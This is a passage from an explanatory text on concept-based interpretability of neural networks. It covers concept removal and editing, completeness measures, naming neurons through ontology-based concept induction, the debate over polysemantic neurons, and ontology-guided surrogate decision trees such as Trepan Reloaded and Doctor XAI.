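A probe could detect where phrases start, but removing this information did not reduce accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy far more than random removal did, which suggests that BERT uses it. Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about grammatical relations, but the evidence is weaker because the procedure removed 738 directions, and removing that many at random reduced accuracy almost as much.

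In these runs, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, while random removal lowered it to 57.5 percent. Across the six properties tested with the word included, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal.

Removing a concept can give misleading results when concepts are correlated. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for conditions that should favour the probe. For example, a classifier that predicts a person's profession might use a representation that stores profession and gender in separate numbers. A probe could predict gender perfectly from the gender number alone, but the usual training methods maximise the margin between the two groups.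 If profession helps to separate the examples closest to the boundary, the probe can widen the margin by using profession too. Subtracting the probe's direction then damages the information about profession, so a classifier that never used gender gets worse. In amnesic probing, this drop would count as evidence that the classifier used gender. In the paper's experiments, the damage grew with the correlation until the classifier was only guessing.

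Elazar and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. After removing a property, they gave its true values back to the model and retrained the layer that predicts the word. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 74 percent for grammatical relations, so that removal must have destroyed other information too. They accept that even a full recovery does not prove that the removal affected only the intended property.

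Activation patching, the copying experiment Huang and Chang used on their shape-counting network, can complement removal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that removal tests whether a model needs the information, while copying activations from an input with the property into the model's run on an input without it tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

### Editing the concept in the input

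One can also leave the inside of the model alone and change the picture. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal effect of a concept *C* on a classifier *f* as

CaCE(*C*, *f*) = E[*f*(*x*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*x*) | do(*C* = 0)].

E stands for the average over pictures. The operator "do" means setting the concept while keeping everything else in the picture the same. Comparing photographs that show a striped chest with photographs that don't doesn't keep everything else the same, because in the sparrow data the striped birds also have white throats.

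Goyal and colleagues trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one dataset, 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's answer, so colour had an effect of 0, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. When they raised the share to 99 percent, the network did rely on colour, with an effect of 0.58 out of a possible 1, and the TCAV score was again 1.0. They suspect that the correlation in the data distorted the TCAV score. Another possible reason is that TCAV counts only the sign of the network's sensitivity to a concept, so a negligible sensitivity that is positive for every picture also produces a score of 1.0.

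Removing the stripes from a photographed bird is harder than recolouring a bar. For such cases, Goyal and colleagues train a generative model that produces pictures from a class label, a concept label and a code for everything else. Changing only the concept label gives a pair of pictures to compare. They tested this on photographs of bathrooms and showers after pasting an object into 95 percent of the bathrooms and 5 percent of the showers. The object's true effect was 0.60. The method estimated 0.54 when the model generated both pictures in each pair, but only 0.26 when it generated an edited version of a real photograph to compare with the original.

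The generator learns from data with the same correlations, so it may add cars to a street when it is meant to add only a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the class label itself, treated as a concept, has a large effect and that a meaningless label assigned at random has none. An estimate that fails these checks is probably wrong, but one that passes may be wrong too.

Even a perfect editor can produce pictures unlike anything in the training data, such as a Savannah sparrow with a plain chest. LIME and SHAP have the same weakness. The definition also cannot be applied to mutually exclusive concepts, because a bird's wing cannot become entirely red while staying entirely blue.

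### Completeness

The tests so far take one concept at a time, and a model may depend on others that nobody tried. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, ask how much of a model's performance a whole set of concepts can account for. They score how closely each part of an input matches each concept vector, train a small network to turn these scores back into a representation, and feed the result to the original prediction head. The *completeness* of the set is

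(*a*_concepts − *a*_chance) / (*a*_model − *a*_chance),

where *a*_concepts is the best accuracy obtainable in this way, *a*_model is the accuracy of the original model and *a*_chance is that of random guessing.

Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each concept occurs half the time. Knowing only the first concept predicts the output no better than guessing at random, so its completeness is 0, while the two together have a completeness of 1. TCAV could miss both, because strengthening either concept raises the output when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present. About half the sensitivities are therefore positive, as they would be for a random vector.

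Yeh and colleagues applied their measure to a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90 percent accuracy. Four concepts that their algorithm found automatically had a completeness of 0.97, which by the formula means that these concepts alone give an accuracy of about 89 percent. One concept responded to phrases with words such as "worst" and "awful". Adding five such phrases to every test review lowered the average score from 0.52 to 0.10, so the network did react to them. To measure each concept's contribution, Yeh and colleagues use a method called ConceptSHAP, which computes Shapley values with completeness as the payoff.

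In September 2026, Kůr and colleagues related completeness to a quantity that is easier to measure. They consider methods with an encoder *E*, which turns a representation *z* into concept values, and a decoder *D*, which tries to rebuild *z* from them. Three errors matter, each of them a root mean square over the same distribution of inputs:

- The *reconstruction error* is the distance between the representation *h*(*x*) and the rebuilt one, *D*(*E*(*h*(*x*))).
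- The *fidelity error* is the distance between the model's output and the output that the same head *g* gives for the rebuilt representation.
- The *completeness error* is the smallest error with which any function of the concept values could reproduce the model's outputs.

The result is that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error.

The first inequality holds because decoding the concept values and then applying *g* is one of the functions that the completeness error allows. The second requires *g* to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a constant *L* such that moving the representation by a distance *d* changes the output by at most *L* · *d*. Many common prediction heads satisfy this. If *g* is a weighted sum with one output, *L* is the length of its weight vector.

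The running example shows how loose the second inequality can be. Suppose the only concept is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and the decoder rebuilds (2, 1) as 2*v* = (1.2, 1.6), which is a distance of 1 from the original. The head that reads (0.8, −0.6) has *L* = 1, and its output changes from 1 to 0, the largest change the bound allows. The head that reads *v* also has *L* = 1, but its output stays at 2. Kůr and colleagues measured this gap on ResNet-50, a standard image network. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier, mainly because most reconstruction errors lay in directions that barely affect the head's output.

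None of the three errors depends on the concepts' names, so swapping the names "striped chest" and "white throat" changes none of them. An encoder that copies the representation and treats each number in it as a concept has no error, even if nobody can say what those numbers mean. A low completeness error also doesn't prove that a network uses a concept. In the two-species data, the outputs of a network that looks only at the throat can be reproduced almost as well from "striped chest" as from "white throat".

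### Letting an algorithm find the concepts

Like Yeh and colleagues' algorithm, several other methods propose concepts without labelled examples. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) cuts the images of a class into segments at several resolutions and groups similar ones. Each group serves as an example set for TCAV, but as Lee and colleagues note, a person has to inspect the groups to see what they show. Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE) approximates a network's feature maps as sums of a few recurring patterns with no negative weights. It maps where each pattern occurs in the image and calculates the pattern's contribution to the class score. CRAFT finds its patterns in random crops of images and repeats the search at other layers, which splits concepts into sub-concepts. Kůr and colleagues' bounds apply to all three methods when each is written as an encoder and a decoder.

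Yeh and colleagues compared such methods on artificial images whose labels were determined by five of fifteen shapes. Users looked at examples of each discovered concept and named the shape the examples had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes with Yeh and colleagues' own method and three with a version of ACE. The common property is often less obvious in photographs. Concept induction searches an ontology for a description that fits the examples, instead of relying on a person's impression.

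### Choosing concepts from a knowledge graph

Someone who wants to test a concept of their own needs pictures or sentences that show it, but labelled collections cover few concepts. *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) uses knowledge graphs to find examples for concepts that these collections lack. The main graphs are WordNet, an expert-maintained database of word meanings, and Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia and its sister projects.

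A user who types "house" chooses between a building, a television drama, a style of dance music and a chamber of the United States Congress. The program then shows examples, and the user can move up the graph to "building" or down to "cottage" until the examples match what they had in mind. The pictures come from Wikimedia Commons, where many files link to a Wikidata entry, and the sentences come from Wikipedia. The program found 31,158 pictures for "cat", compared with 1,080 in Pascal VOC, a standard labelled collection.

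Tětková and colleagues also tested whether models arrange concepts as the graph does. They trained a concept vector for each of dozens of sports, fruits and motor vehicles, then drew three concepts at a time, two from one group and one from another. Of the three possible pairs, two fruits or two vehicles had the most similar vectors in about 90 percent of their draws, two sports in about 60 percent, and unrelated pairs in about 10 percent. Both image and text networks showed this pattern. The results are evidence about how the models encode these concepts, but the experiment did not test whether any prediction depends on them.

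The direction of a concept vector still depends on the source of the example pictures. Probes trained on Wikimedia pictures also worked on Pascal VOC pictures, with 73 to 97 percent accuracy in the later layers of networks fine-tuned for classification. But vectors for the same concept from the two collections had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Since a TCAV score depends on the vector's direction, two people who test the same model for "cat" with different pictures may get different scores.

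## How can an ontology name what a hidden neuron responds to?

The tests in the previous section start with a concept that a person has chosen and look for it in the model. Researchers can also start with a part of the model, usually a *neuron*, and look for a concept that describes it. A neuron computes one of the numbers in a representation, and this number is its *activation* for the input. If a neuron in a bird classifier had high activations for photographs of striped chests and low ones for all others, "striped chest" would be a natural name for it. Checking every neuron by eye takes too long in a large network, so researchers have automated the search. The names it can find depend on the vocabulary they give it.

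### Matching neurons with labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues proposed Network Dissection, an early method of this kind, in 2017. It treats each feature map of a convolutional network as one neuron, with an activation at every position of the image. The method marks the positions with the highest activations and compares them with regions that people have outlined and labelled as colours, textures, materials, parts, objects or scenes. A label's score is the number of pixels in both the marked and the outlined regions, divided by the number in at least one of them. The label with the highest score becomes the neuron's name.

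Suppose a neuron's marked region has 100 pixels, with 40 on crosswalks and 40 on zebras, and each label covers 60 pixels in all. "Crosswalk" and "zebra" then each score 40/120, or 0.33. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended the method to logical combinations of labels. "Crosswalk or zebra" scores 80/140, or 0.57, so it describes the neuron better than either label alone, and a reader might guess that the neuron detects stripes. Mu and Andreas found some neurons that responded to an abstract concept and others that responded to several unrelated ones.

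Both methods need images with pixel-level outlines, which are expensive to produce. Concept induction needs only a list of the objects in each image and takes its logical vocabulary from an ontology.

### Searching an ontology for a label

A concept induction program takes the ontology, a set of positive examples that the class expression should fit, and a set of negative examples that it should exclude. DL-Learner, an established program, refines candidate expressions step by step, for example by replacing a class with one of its subclasses or by adding a second condition. This takes a lot of logical reasoning, which makes DL-Learner slow on large ontologies. ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Individuals) is faster because it searches a more restricted set of expressions.

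Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used ECII to name neurons. Their procedure for one neuron is:

1. Run a collection of annotated images through the network and record the neuron's activation for each.
2. Find the highest activation. Images that reach at least 80 percent of it are the positive examples, and images that reach at most 20 percent are the negative ones. Ignore the rest.
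3. Match the images' object labels to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. An image with the annotation "door" becomes an image that contains a member of the class "door".
4. Let ECII search for class expressions and rank them by coverage. The best one is the neuron's proposed label.
5. Search Google Images for the label and check whether the new pictures activate the neuron.

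*Coverage* is the share of examples that an expression sorts correctly:

coverage = (positive examples that fit + negative examples that do not fit) / all examples.

Suppose a neuron has four positive and six negative images. Three of the positives show a road, one with a car, one with a bus and one with a truck, and the fourth shows only a pavement. The negatives are a car in a showroom, an empty road, and four images of kitchens and bedrooms.

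| Expression | Positives that fit | Negatives that fit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a car | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.6 |
| Contains a vehicle | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.8 |
| Contains a vehicle and a road | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.9 |

"Contains a vehicle" fits three positives and does not fit five negatives, so it is correct for 8 out of 10 examples. No annotation mentions vehicles, but the program can use the term because the hierarchy places cars, buses and trucks under it.

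Coverage is a poor guide to whether a label fits a neuron when the negative examples greatly outnumber the positive ones, as they did in Dalal and colleagues' experiment. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, an expression that fits no image has a coverage of 0.99. All the labels that ECII proposed had a coverage of at least 0.96, including "paper towels and jar", although none of the new pictures with that label activated the neuron. The evidence for a label therefore has to come from the new pictures in step 5.

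### Naming the neurons of a scene classifier

Dalal and colleagues trained several image networks to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, highways and streets, and kept the most accurate, a ResNet50V2 that classified 86 percent of the validation images correctly. The images came from ADE20K, a collection of more than 27,000 pictures with object annotations. Training did not use these annotations. The researchers examined the 64 neurons in the network's last hidden layer, using 1,370 images for steps 1 and 2.

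For one neuron, ECII returned the label "cross_walk". Dalal and colleagues collected 233 new pictures for this term from Google Images and used 186 of them for a first check. Of these, 88.7 percent activated the neuron, compared with 28.9 percent of the pictures for all other labels. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80 percent of its pictures activated the neuron. The remaining 47 crosswalk pictures produced an average activation of 4.17, compared with 0.67 for other pictures, a highly significant difference.

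The exceptions suggest what else the neuron might respond to. Most of the crosswalk pictures that failed to activate it were computer-generated, while the network was trained on photographs. One showed mainly sky and a sign, and no ground. Several pictures of other things that activated the neuron contained different parts of roads, or bushes. ECII's third-ranked expression for this neuron was "bushes, bush", and 48 percent of the pictures for that term activated it.

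Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two other ways of proposing labels. The first, CLIP-Dissect by Oikarinen and Weng, needs no annotations. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to score how well each of 20,000 common English words matches the images that activate a neuron. For the second, they gave the language model GPT-4 the object labels from the positive images and from some of the negative ones, and asked which objects or scenes set the positive images apart.

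| | Concept induction | GPT-4 | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct validated labels, as reported | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Neurons with a validated label | 19 | 25 | 8 |
| Distinct concepts proposed | 69 | 21 | 22 |
| Mean accuracy of linear probes (%) | 91.5 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Mean accuracy of non-linear probes (%) | 91.5 | 88.9 | 92.6 |

Dalal and colleagues base their conclusion that concept induction performs best on the first row, but the detailed results support slightly different figures. Concept induction named 19 neurons with 18 distinct labels, because two neurons share the label "skyscraper", and the validated GPT-4 labels include 14 distinct ones. GPT-4 named more neurons by reusing broad labels such as "street scene" and "living room", which convey less about which objects in a picture a neuron responds to. Many of these labels are close to the ten classes the network was trained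 to recognise.

The last two rows come from probes trained to detect each proposed concept from all 64 activations together. The small differences between concept induction and CLIP-Dissect in these rows are not statistically significant. Dalal and colleagues point out that the 22 most accurate of concept induction's 69 concepts average 96 percent with linear probes. But this compares the best concepts from concept induction with all the concepts from CLIP-Dissect, so it does not show that concept induction is more accurate.

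### How much does a validated label establish?

Several labels for the same neuron can pass the test. In each cell of the next table, the first percentage is the share of that label's pictures that activated the neuron, and the second is the corresponding share for the method's other labels.

| Neuron | Concept induction | GPT-4 | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk (89, 29) | street scene (92, 30) | restaurants (32, 34) |
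| 3 | night table (90, 57) | bedroom (98, 63) | dresser (95, 66) |
| 49 | footboard and chain (89, 67) | bedroom (96, 36) | bedroom (96, 56) |

Every label here except "restaurants" was validated, although the labels mean different things. Neuron 1 could respond to crosswalks or to streets in general, since pictures found with the word "crosswalk" nearly always show a street. Distinguishing the two would require pictures of streets without crosswalks, or pictures edited to remove only the crosswalk. For neuron 49, "bedroom" separates the two groups of pictures much better than "footboard and chain" does. The second percentages come from different collections of pictures, so small differences between methods mean little, but a gap of 60 points against one of 22 is hard to explain by the choice of pictures.

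Twelve of the 19 neurons that concept induction named have two-part labels, such as "shower stall and cistern". Dalal and colleagues searched for pictures that matched both parts, so the test shows that the neuron responds when both objects are likely to be present. It does not show that both are necessary, because a neuron that responds to any shower stall would also pass.

A validated label shows an association between the neuron and the pictures, but not whether the network uses the neuron to recognise a scene, because none of these tests involves changing the neuron's activation and observing the output. One could find out by setting the crosswalk neuron to zero for pictures of streets and checking whether the score for "street" falls.

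The thresholds also affect which neurons get a name. Dalal and colleagues call their 80 percent requirement for confirming a label "somewhat arbitrary". It excluded "skyscraper and river", which activated its neuron for 78 percent of its own pictures and 35 percent of others. "Central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway, passed with 96 percent, even though 85 percent of unrelated pictures also activated its neuron. It is also unclear what counts as activation in these figures. The stated criterion is 80 percent of the neuron's maximum activation, but the median for unrelated pictures was only 3.6, less than half the median of 8.1 for pictures of central reservations. If 85 percent of the unrelated pictures met the criterion, the cutoff actually used must have been much lower.

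Concept induction can only use objects that somebody has annotated. If the annotators of ADE20K had not listed crosswalks, ECII could not have proposed the term, however large the ontology. The program also matched annotations to Wikipedia classes only when the spelling was identical, so an unusual spelling could exclude an object from the search. The ontology's hierarchy had little visible effect on the results. Nearly all the validated labels name specific objects, and none is a broad category such as "vehicle" or "furniture", although the ability to use such categories is a main reason for preferring an ontology to a word list.

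Most of the 64 neurons remained unnamed. No image activated 14 of them, and another 31 had no validated label. Some of those 31 may respond to properties rather than objects, such as a colour or the brightness of a room, which the annotations have no terms for.

### Using texture instead of objects

In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) replaced the object annotations with measurements of the image. Earlier work had shown that networks trained on photographs of crops and weeds could often classify a picture from a patch only 20 pixels wide, which usually showed little besides background. In WeedCrop, a collection with two classes, they classified 91 percent of such patches correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Dalal and colleagues investigated which visual properties of the patches the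 networks' neurons respond to.

A list of objects is of little use for describing a patch of soil, so the researchers described each patch with 338 numbers that measure properties such as edges, texture and the distribution of brightness. They divided the range of each number into intervals and made each interval a class in an ontology. For example, one class contains images whose response to a certain Gabor filter is between 0.105 and 0.150. A Gabor filter detects stripe-like texture of a particular width and direction. DL-Learner then spent up to 60 seconds searching for an expression that separated patches with high activations from patches with low ones.

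The study covered five collections of photographs, five patch positions, four network architectures and three depths within each network. At each depth, it examined 50 neurons. This was a favourable sample, because the neurons were chosen for varied activations and for a correlation with the network's confidence in its predictions.

The researchers validated expressions on patches they had set aside. Patches that fitted an expression had to activate the neuron significantly more strongly than the others, with a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly drawn fitting patch has a higher activation than a randomly drawn non-fitting patch, minus the probability that it has a lower one.

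DL-Learner found an expression for 77,027 of the 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements. Of those, 48,013 could be tested and 13,164 were validated, which is 27.4 percent of the tested combinations and 12.5 percent of all combinations. The average validation rate was 40.2 percent in the middle layers, 26.9 percent in the layers after those and 12.0 percent in the deep layers.

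This decline fits the common view that early and middle layers of image networks respond to texture and edges, while later ones respond to whole objects, but part of it comes from the study's design. The researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which measurements to test at each depth, and as a result they tested edges and Gabor filters, the two families with the highest validation rates, only in the middle layers. Tamura features, which approximate how people perceive coarseness and contrast, allow a fairer comparison because they were tested at all three depths. Their validation rate fell with depth from 55.2 to 46.6 to 33.6 percent, so depth seems to matter, though less than the overall averages suggest.

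One might expect that the more a network relies on background, the more of its neurons would have an explanation in terms of background patches. The results did not follow this pattern:

| Collection | Patch accuracy above chance (percentage points) | Validation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0 |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0 |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2 |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5 |
| Oxford flowers | 0.7 | 28.0 |

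Five collections are too few to rule out a relationship. But one column measures whether a patch contains enough information for the network to classify it, while the other measures whether a neuron's activations follow one of the available measurements. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi note that their associations do not establish which properties cause a network's decisions, and propose changing those properties in the input as a next step.

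Measurements remove the need for annotators, but they make the labels harder to understand. Most people can picture a crosswalk, but few could recognise an interval of a Gabor filter's response in an image, even though the interval is exactly defined. Someone still has to translate it into a term such as "fine diagonal stripes".

### Are single neurons the right unit?

Concept induction gave each neuron of the scene classifier a single name, which works only if a neuron has something like a single meaning. In the agricultural study, a neuron could have several expressions, one for each family of measurements, but each expression still described a single neuron. In the scene classifier, ECII proposed "fire hydrant" for neuron 20, but only 6 percent of new pictures of fire hydrants activated it, compared with 13 percent of other pictures. Probes that read all 64 neurons detected fire hydrants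 with 93 to 96 percent accuracy, so the layer contained the information, but probably in a pattern across several neurons.

Many researchers came to think that neurons usually respond to a mix of unrelated concepts, a property they call *polysemanticity*. A famous neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they seldom interfere with each other. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) still described widespread polysemanticity as a fundamental difficulty in interpreting language models' neurons. Because of polysemanticity, much research has moved to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once.

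Several publications in 2026 challenged this view, mostly with evidence from language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Many neurons in the late layers of the image network InceptionV1 had seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of concepts. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars of all kinds,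 instead of combining unrelated ones.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata stresses that they depend on what counts as a single concept and on how many of the weak activations are included. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to steam engines and sea voyages in general. Concept induction, with its 80 percent threshold, would probably name this neuron "Titanic". A lower threshold would add the voyages, and whether they belong to the same concept is partly a matter of definition.

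A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the focus on strong activations. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word or word fragment through only a few of its many subnetworks. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in these subnetworks to zero at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could distinguish, with 95 percent accuracy, passages that activate the neuron from random text. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found that the number of distinct roles is usually small.

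Concept induction names a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what a neuron contributes to the model's output, in an Anthropic study titled *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look like an arbitrary mixture, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The program is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel is traditionally attributed to John. An existing automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron did not mention the name.

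Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron might still contribute different concepts in different contexts, so this does not show that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning. They also switched neurons off to test whether the model uses them, which the concept induction experiments did not do. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represented concepts related to that fact.

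Explanations can be long even when individual neurons are readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to the Goodfire studies, inneratom-ai (2026) counted the neurons a model must keep for each token (a word or part of a word) to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9 percent. Across 23 open models, larger models in the same family generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron were correctly named, nobody could read a list that long for every token. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the estimate that 90 percent of neurons have one main job.

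In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected single neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are useful when no labels exist, but someone who has labelled examples and only needs to know whether a concept is present is usually better off with a trained classifier.

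## How can ontologies and knowledge graphs explain a model's decisions?

Ontologies and knowledge graphs can help explain a model's decisions as well as the role of a single neuron. Explaining decisions this way introduces a new source of error, because these resources contain facts about the world, not about the model. Suppose a network predicts that a patient with diabetes will develop kidney disease, and a medical knowledge graph records that diabetes can damage the kidneys. An explanation that cites the diabetes would be medically correct, but it would misdescribe the model if the network had relied on how often the patient had been in hospital. In that case, an accurate explanation of the prediction would name the hospital stays, even though they do not cause kidney disease.

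How easily this error arises depends on the graph's role. Some models learn from a knowledge graph and predict missing facts in it, so the graph's facts are part of the prediction. Other methods use an ontology to shape a surrogate model. In other systems, the graph only helps organise or word the explanation, and affects neither the prediction nor a surrogate.

Lécué's paper on knowledge graphs in explainable AI left most of these mechanisms open, and its published reviews from the summer of 2019 were divided over this. One reviewer recommended acceptance. Another recommended rejection, mainly because the role of knowledge graphs was "not convincingly established or explained". The third, Guilin Qi, asked for a major revision, objecting that the part on computer vision contained only questions and that the paper treated a knowledge graph as just a graph, without considering what ontology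 techniques could add. The journal decided on a minor revision. Later systems address these objections more specifically.

### Decision trees that imitate a network

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced Trepan, an algorithm that imitates a trained neural network with a decision tree. A decision tree classifies an input by a series of questions, and a person can follow the path from the first question to the answer. Trepan builds the tree as follows:

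1. Run the training examples through the network and record its answers, which replace the true labels.
2. Choose the question that best separates examples with different answers.
3. In each branch, generate new examples that meet the branch's conditions and let the network classify them.
4. Continue with the branch that has the most room for improvement. Stop when the branches contain almost only one answer each, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

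Step 3 avoids a problem with ordinary tree learners, which run short of data in the deeper branches. The usual measure of success is *fidelity*, the share of examples on which the tree and the network agree. Fidelity is weaker than faithfulness, because a tree can give the same answers as the network for different reasons.

Step 2 uses *information gain*. The entropy *H*(*S*) of a set of examples measures how mixed the answers are. With two possible answers, it is 0 if all examples have the same one and 1 if they are evenly split. The information gain of a feature *X* is the reduction in entropy from splitting the set by that feature:

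IG(*X*, *S*) = *H*(*S*) − Σⱼ (|*S*ⱼ| / |*S*|) · *H*(*S*ⱼ),

where *S*ⱼ contains the examples with the *j*-th value of *X*.

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, changed this rule on the hypothesis that people find trees easier to understand when the questions use general concepts. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, first calculates how specific a feature is:

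IC(*X*) = 1 − log *n*(*X*) / log *N*.

Here *N* is the number of concepts in the ontology and *n*(*X*) is the number that fall under *X*, counting *X* itself and the empty concept. In an ontology with 13 concepts, "entity" covers 12 of them and has an IC of about 0.03, while "loan applicant" covers 2 and has an IC of 0.73. The algorithm then chooses questions by the adjusted gain

IG′(*X*, *S*) = (1 − IC(*X*)) · IG(*X*, *S*).

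A feature that is missing from the ontology gets an adjusted gain of 0, so the tree cannot use it.

In an invented example, a network decides on ten loan applicants. It accepts the five with a good credit history and rejects the others. Four of the five women and one of the five men have a good credit history, as do all three married applicants and two of the seven unmarried ones. The ontology has 13 concepts, including four under "gender" and two under "married", but it leaves out credit history.

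| Feature | Information gain | IC | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit history | 1.00 | not in ontology | 0 |
| Married | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

With one question allowed, the two algorithms produce these trees:

- **Trepan:** Good credit history? If yes, accept. If no, reject. (Fidelity 10 out of 10.)
- **Trepan Reloaded:** Is the applicant a woman? If yes, accept. If no, reject. (Fidelity 8 out of 10.)

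The second tree wrongly suggests that the network discriminates by gender. In a small tree for loan decisions that Confalonieri and colleagues published, the ontology also led the algorithm to use gender first. Credit history and education could not appear in the tree because the ontology had no concepts for them. The researchers wrote the ontology themselves, and their choice of 28 classes limited the reasons the tree could include.

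### Easier to understand, but what exactly?

Confalonieri and colleagues tested their hypothesis with 63 volunteers recruited from students, friends and acquaintances. They trained one network on loan applications and another on heart disease, then extracted trees of three sizes from each, with and without an ontology, making 12 trees in total. Each participant worked on either loans or heart disease. Participants classified cases with a tree, judged statements about, for example, whether education affects loan eligibility, compared pairs of trees, and looked for an action that would change an unfavourable decision.

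| Task | Correct, Trepan (%) | Correct, Trepan Reloaded (%) | Seconds, Trepan | Seconds, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87 | 94 | 43 | 24 |
| Judge a statement | 78 | 90 | 28 | 21 |
| Find an action | 49 | 67 | 117 | 58 |

Participants were also more confident with the ontology-based trees and rated them easier to understand. These trees were slightly simpler in structure, but in the first two tasks the benefit remained after the researchers accounted for complexity. When participants compared the two versions directly, they preferred the ontology-based one for small and medium trees, but for large trees they preferred it only when the trees dealt with loans.

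All these questions were about the tree, not the network. If the ontology has no concept for education, the correct answer to "does education affect the decision?" is no, even if education affects the network's decision. The paired trees also used different features, so the study cannot separate the benefit of general concepts from the effect of leaving some features out.

Average fidelity fell from 92.75 to 92.64 percent for loans and from 89.25 to 88.17 percent for heart disease. *TREPAN Reloaded* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, argues that anyone who accepts no loss of fidelity has to reject every surrogate and keep a network that nobody understands. This is a fair reply to an objection about one percentage point. A larger problem is that trees with nearly the same fidelity can give different reasons. The loan trees agreed with the network about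 equally often whether or not they could include credit history.

### Artificial patients from a medical ontology

Trepan describes a model's behaviour on all inputs. Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020), in *Doctor XAI*, instead build a surrogate for one patient at a time, much as LIME does for one photograph. They explain Doctor AI, a neural network that reads the diagnoses from a patient's past hospital visits and predicts the diagnoses at the next one. The diagnoses are codes from ICD-9, a hierarchical classification of diseases. For example, 276.1 and 276.2 both belong to 276, disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance. The method has four steps:

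1. Find the *k* real patients with the most similar histories.
2. Create artificial patients by deleting groups of related diagnoses from these histories.
3. Let Doctor AI predict the next diagnoses of each artificial patient.
4. Train a decision tree on these predictions. The path that the original patient takes through the tree is the explanation, in the form of a rule.

Step 1 needs a measure of similarity between codes. If *L* is the lowest class that contains both codes, *R* is the root of the hierarchy and *d* counts the links between two points, then

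similarity(*c*₁, *c*₂) = 2*d*(*L*, *R*) / [*d*(*c*₁, *L*) + *d*(*c*₂, *L*) + 2*d*(*L*, *R*)].

If class 276 is three links below the root, the similarity of 276.1 and 276.2 is 6/(1 + 1 + 6) = 0.75. Two codes whose only common ancestor is the root have a similarity of 0. The method compares two visits by how much one list of codes must change to become the other, and replacing a code with a similar one counts as a small change. It then aligns the sequences of visits, so patients with different numbers of visits can still match.

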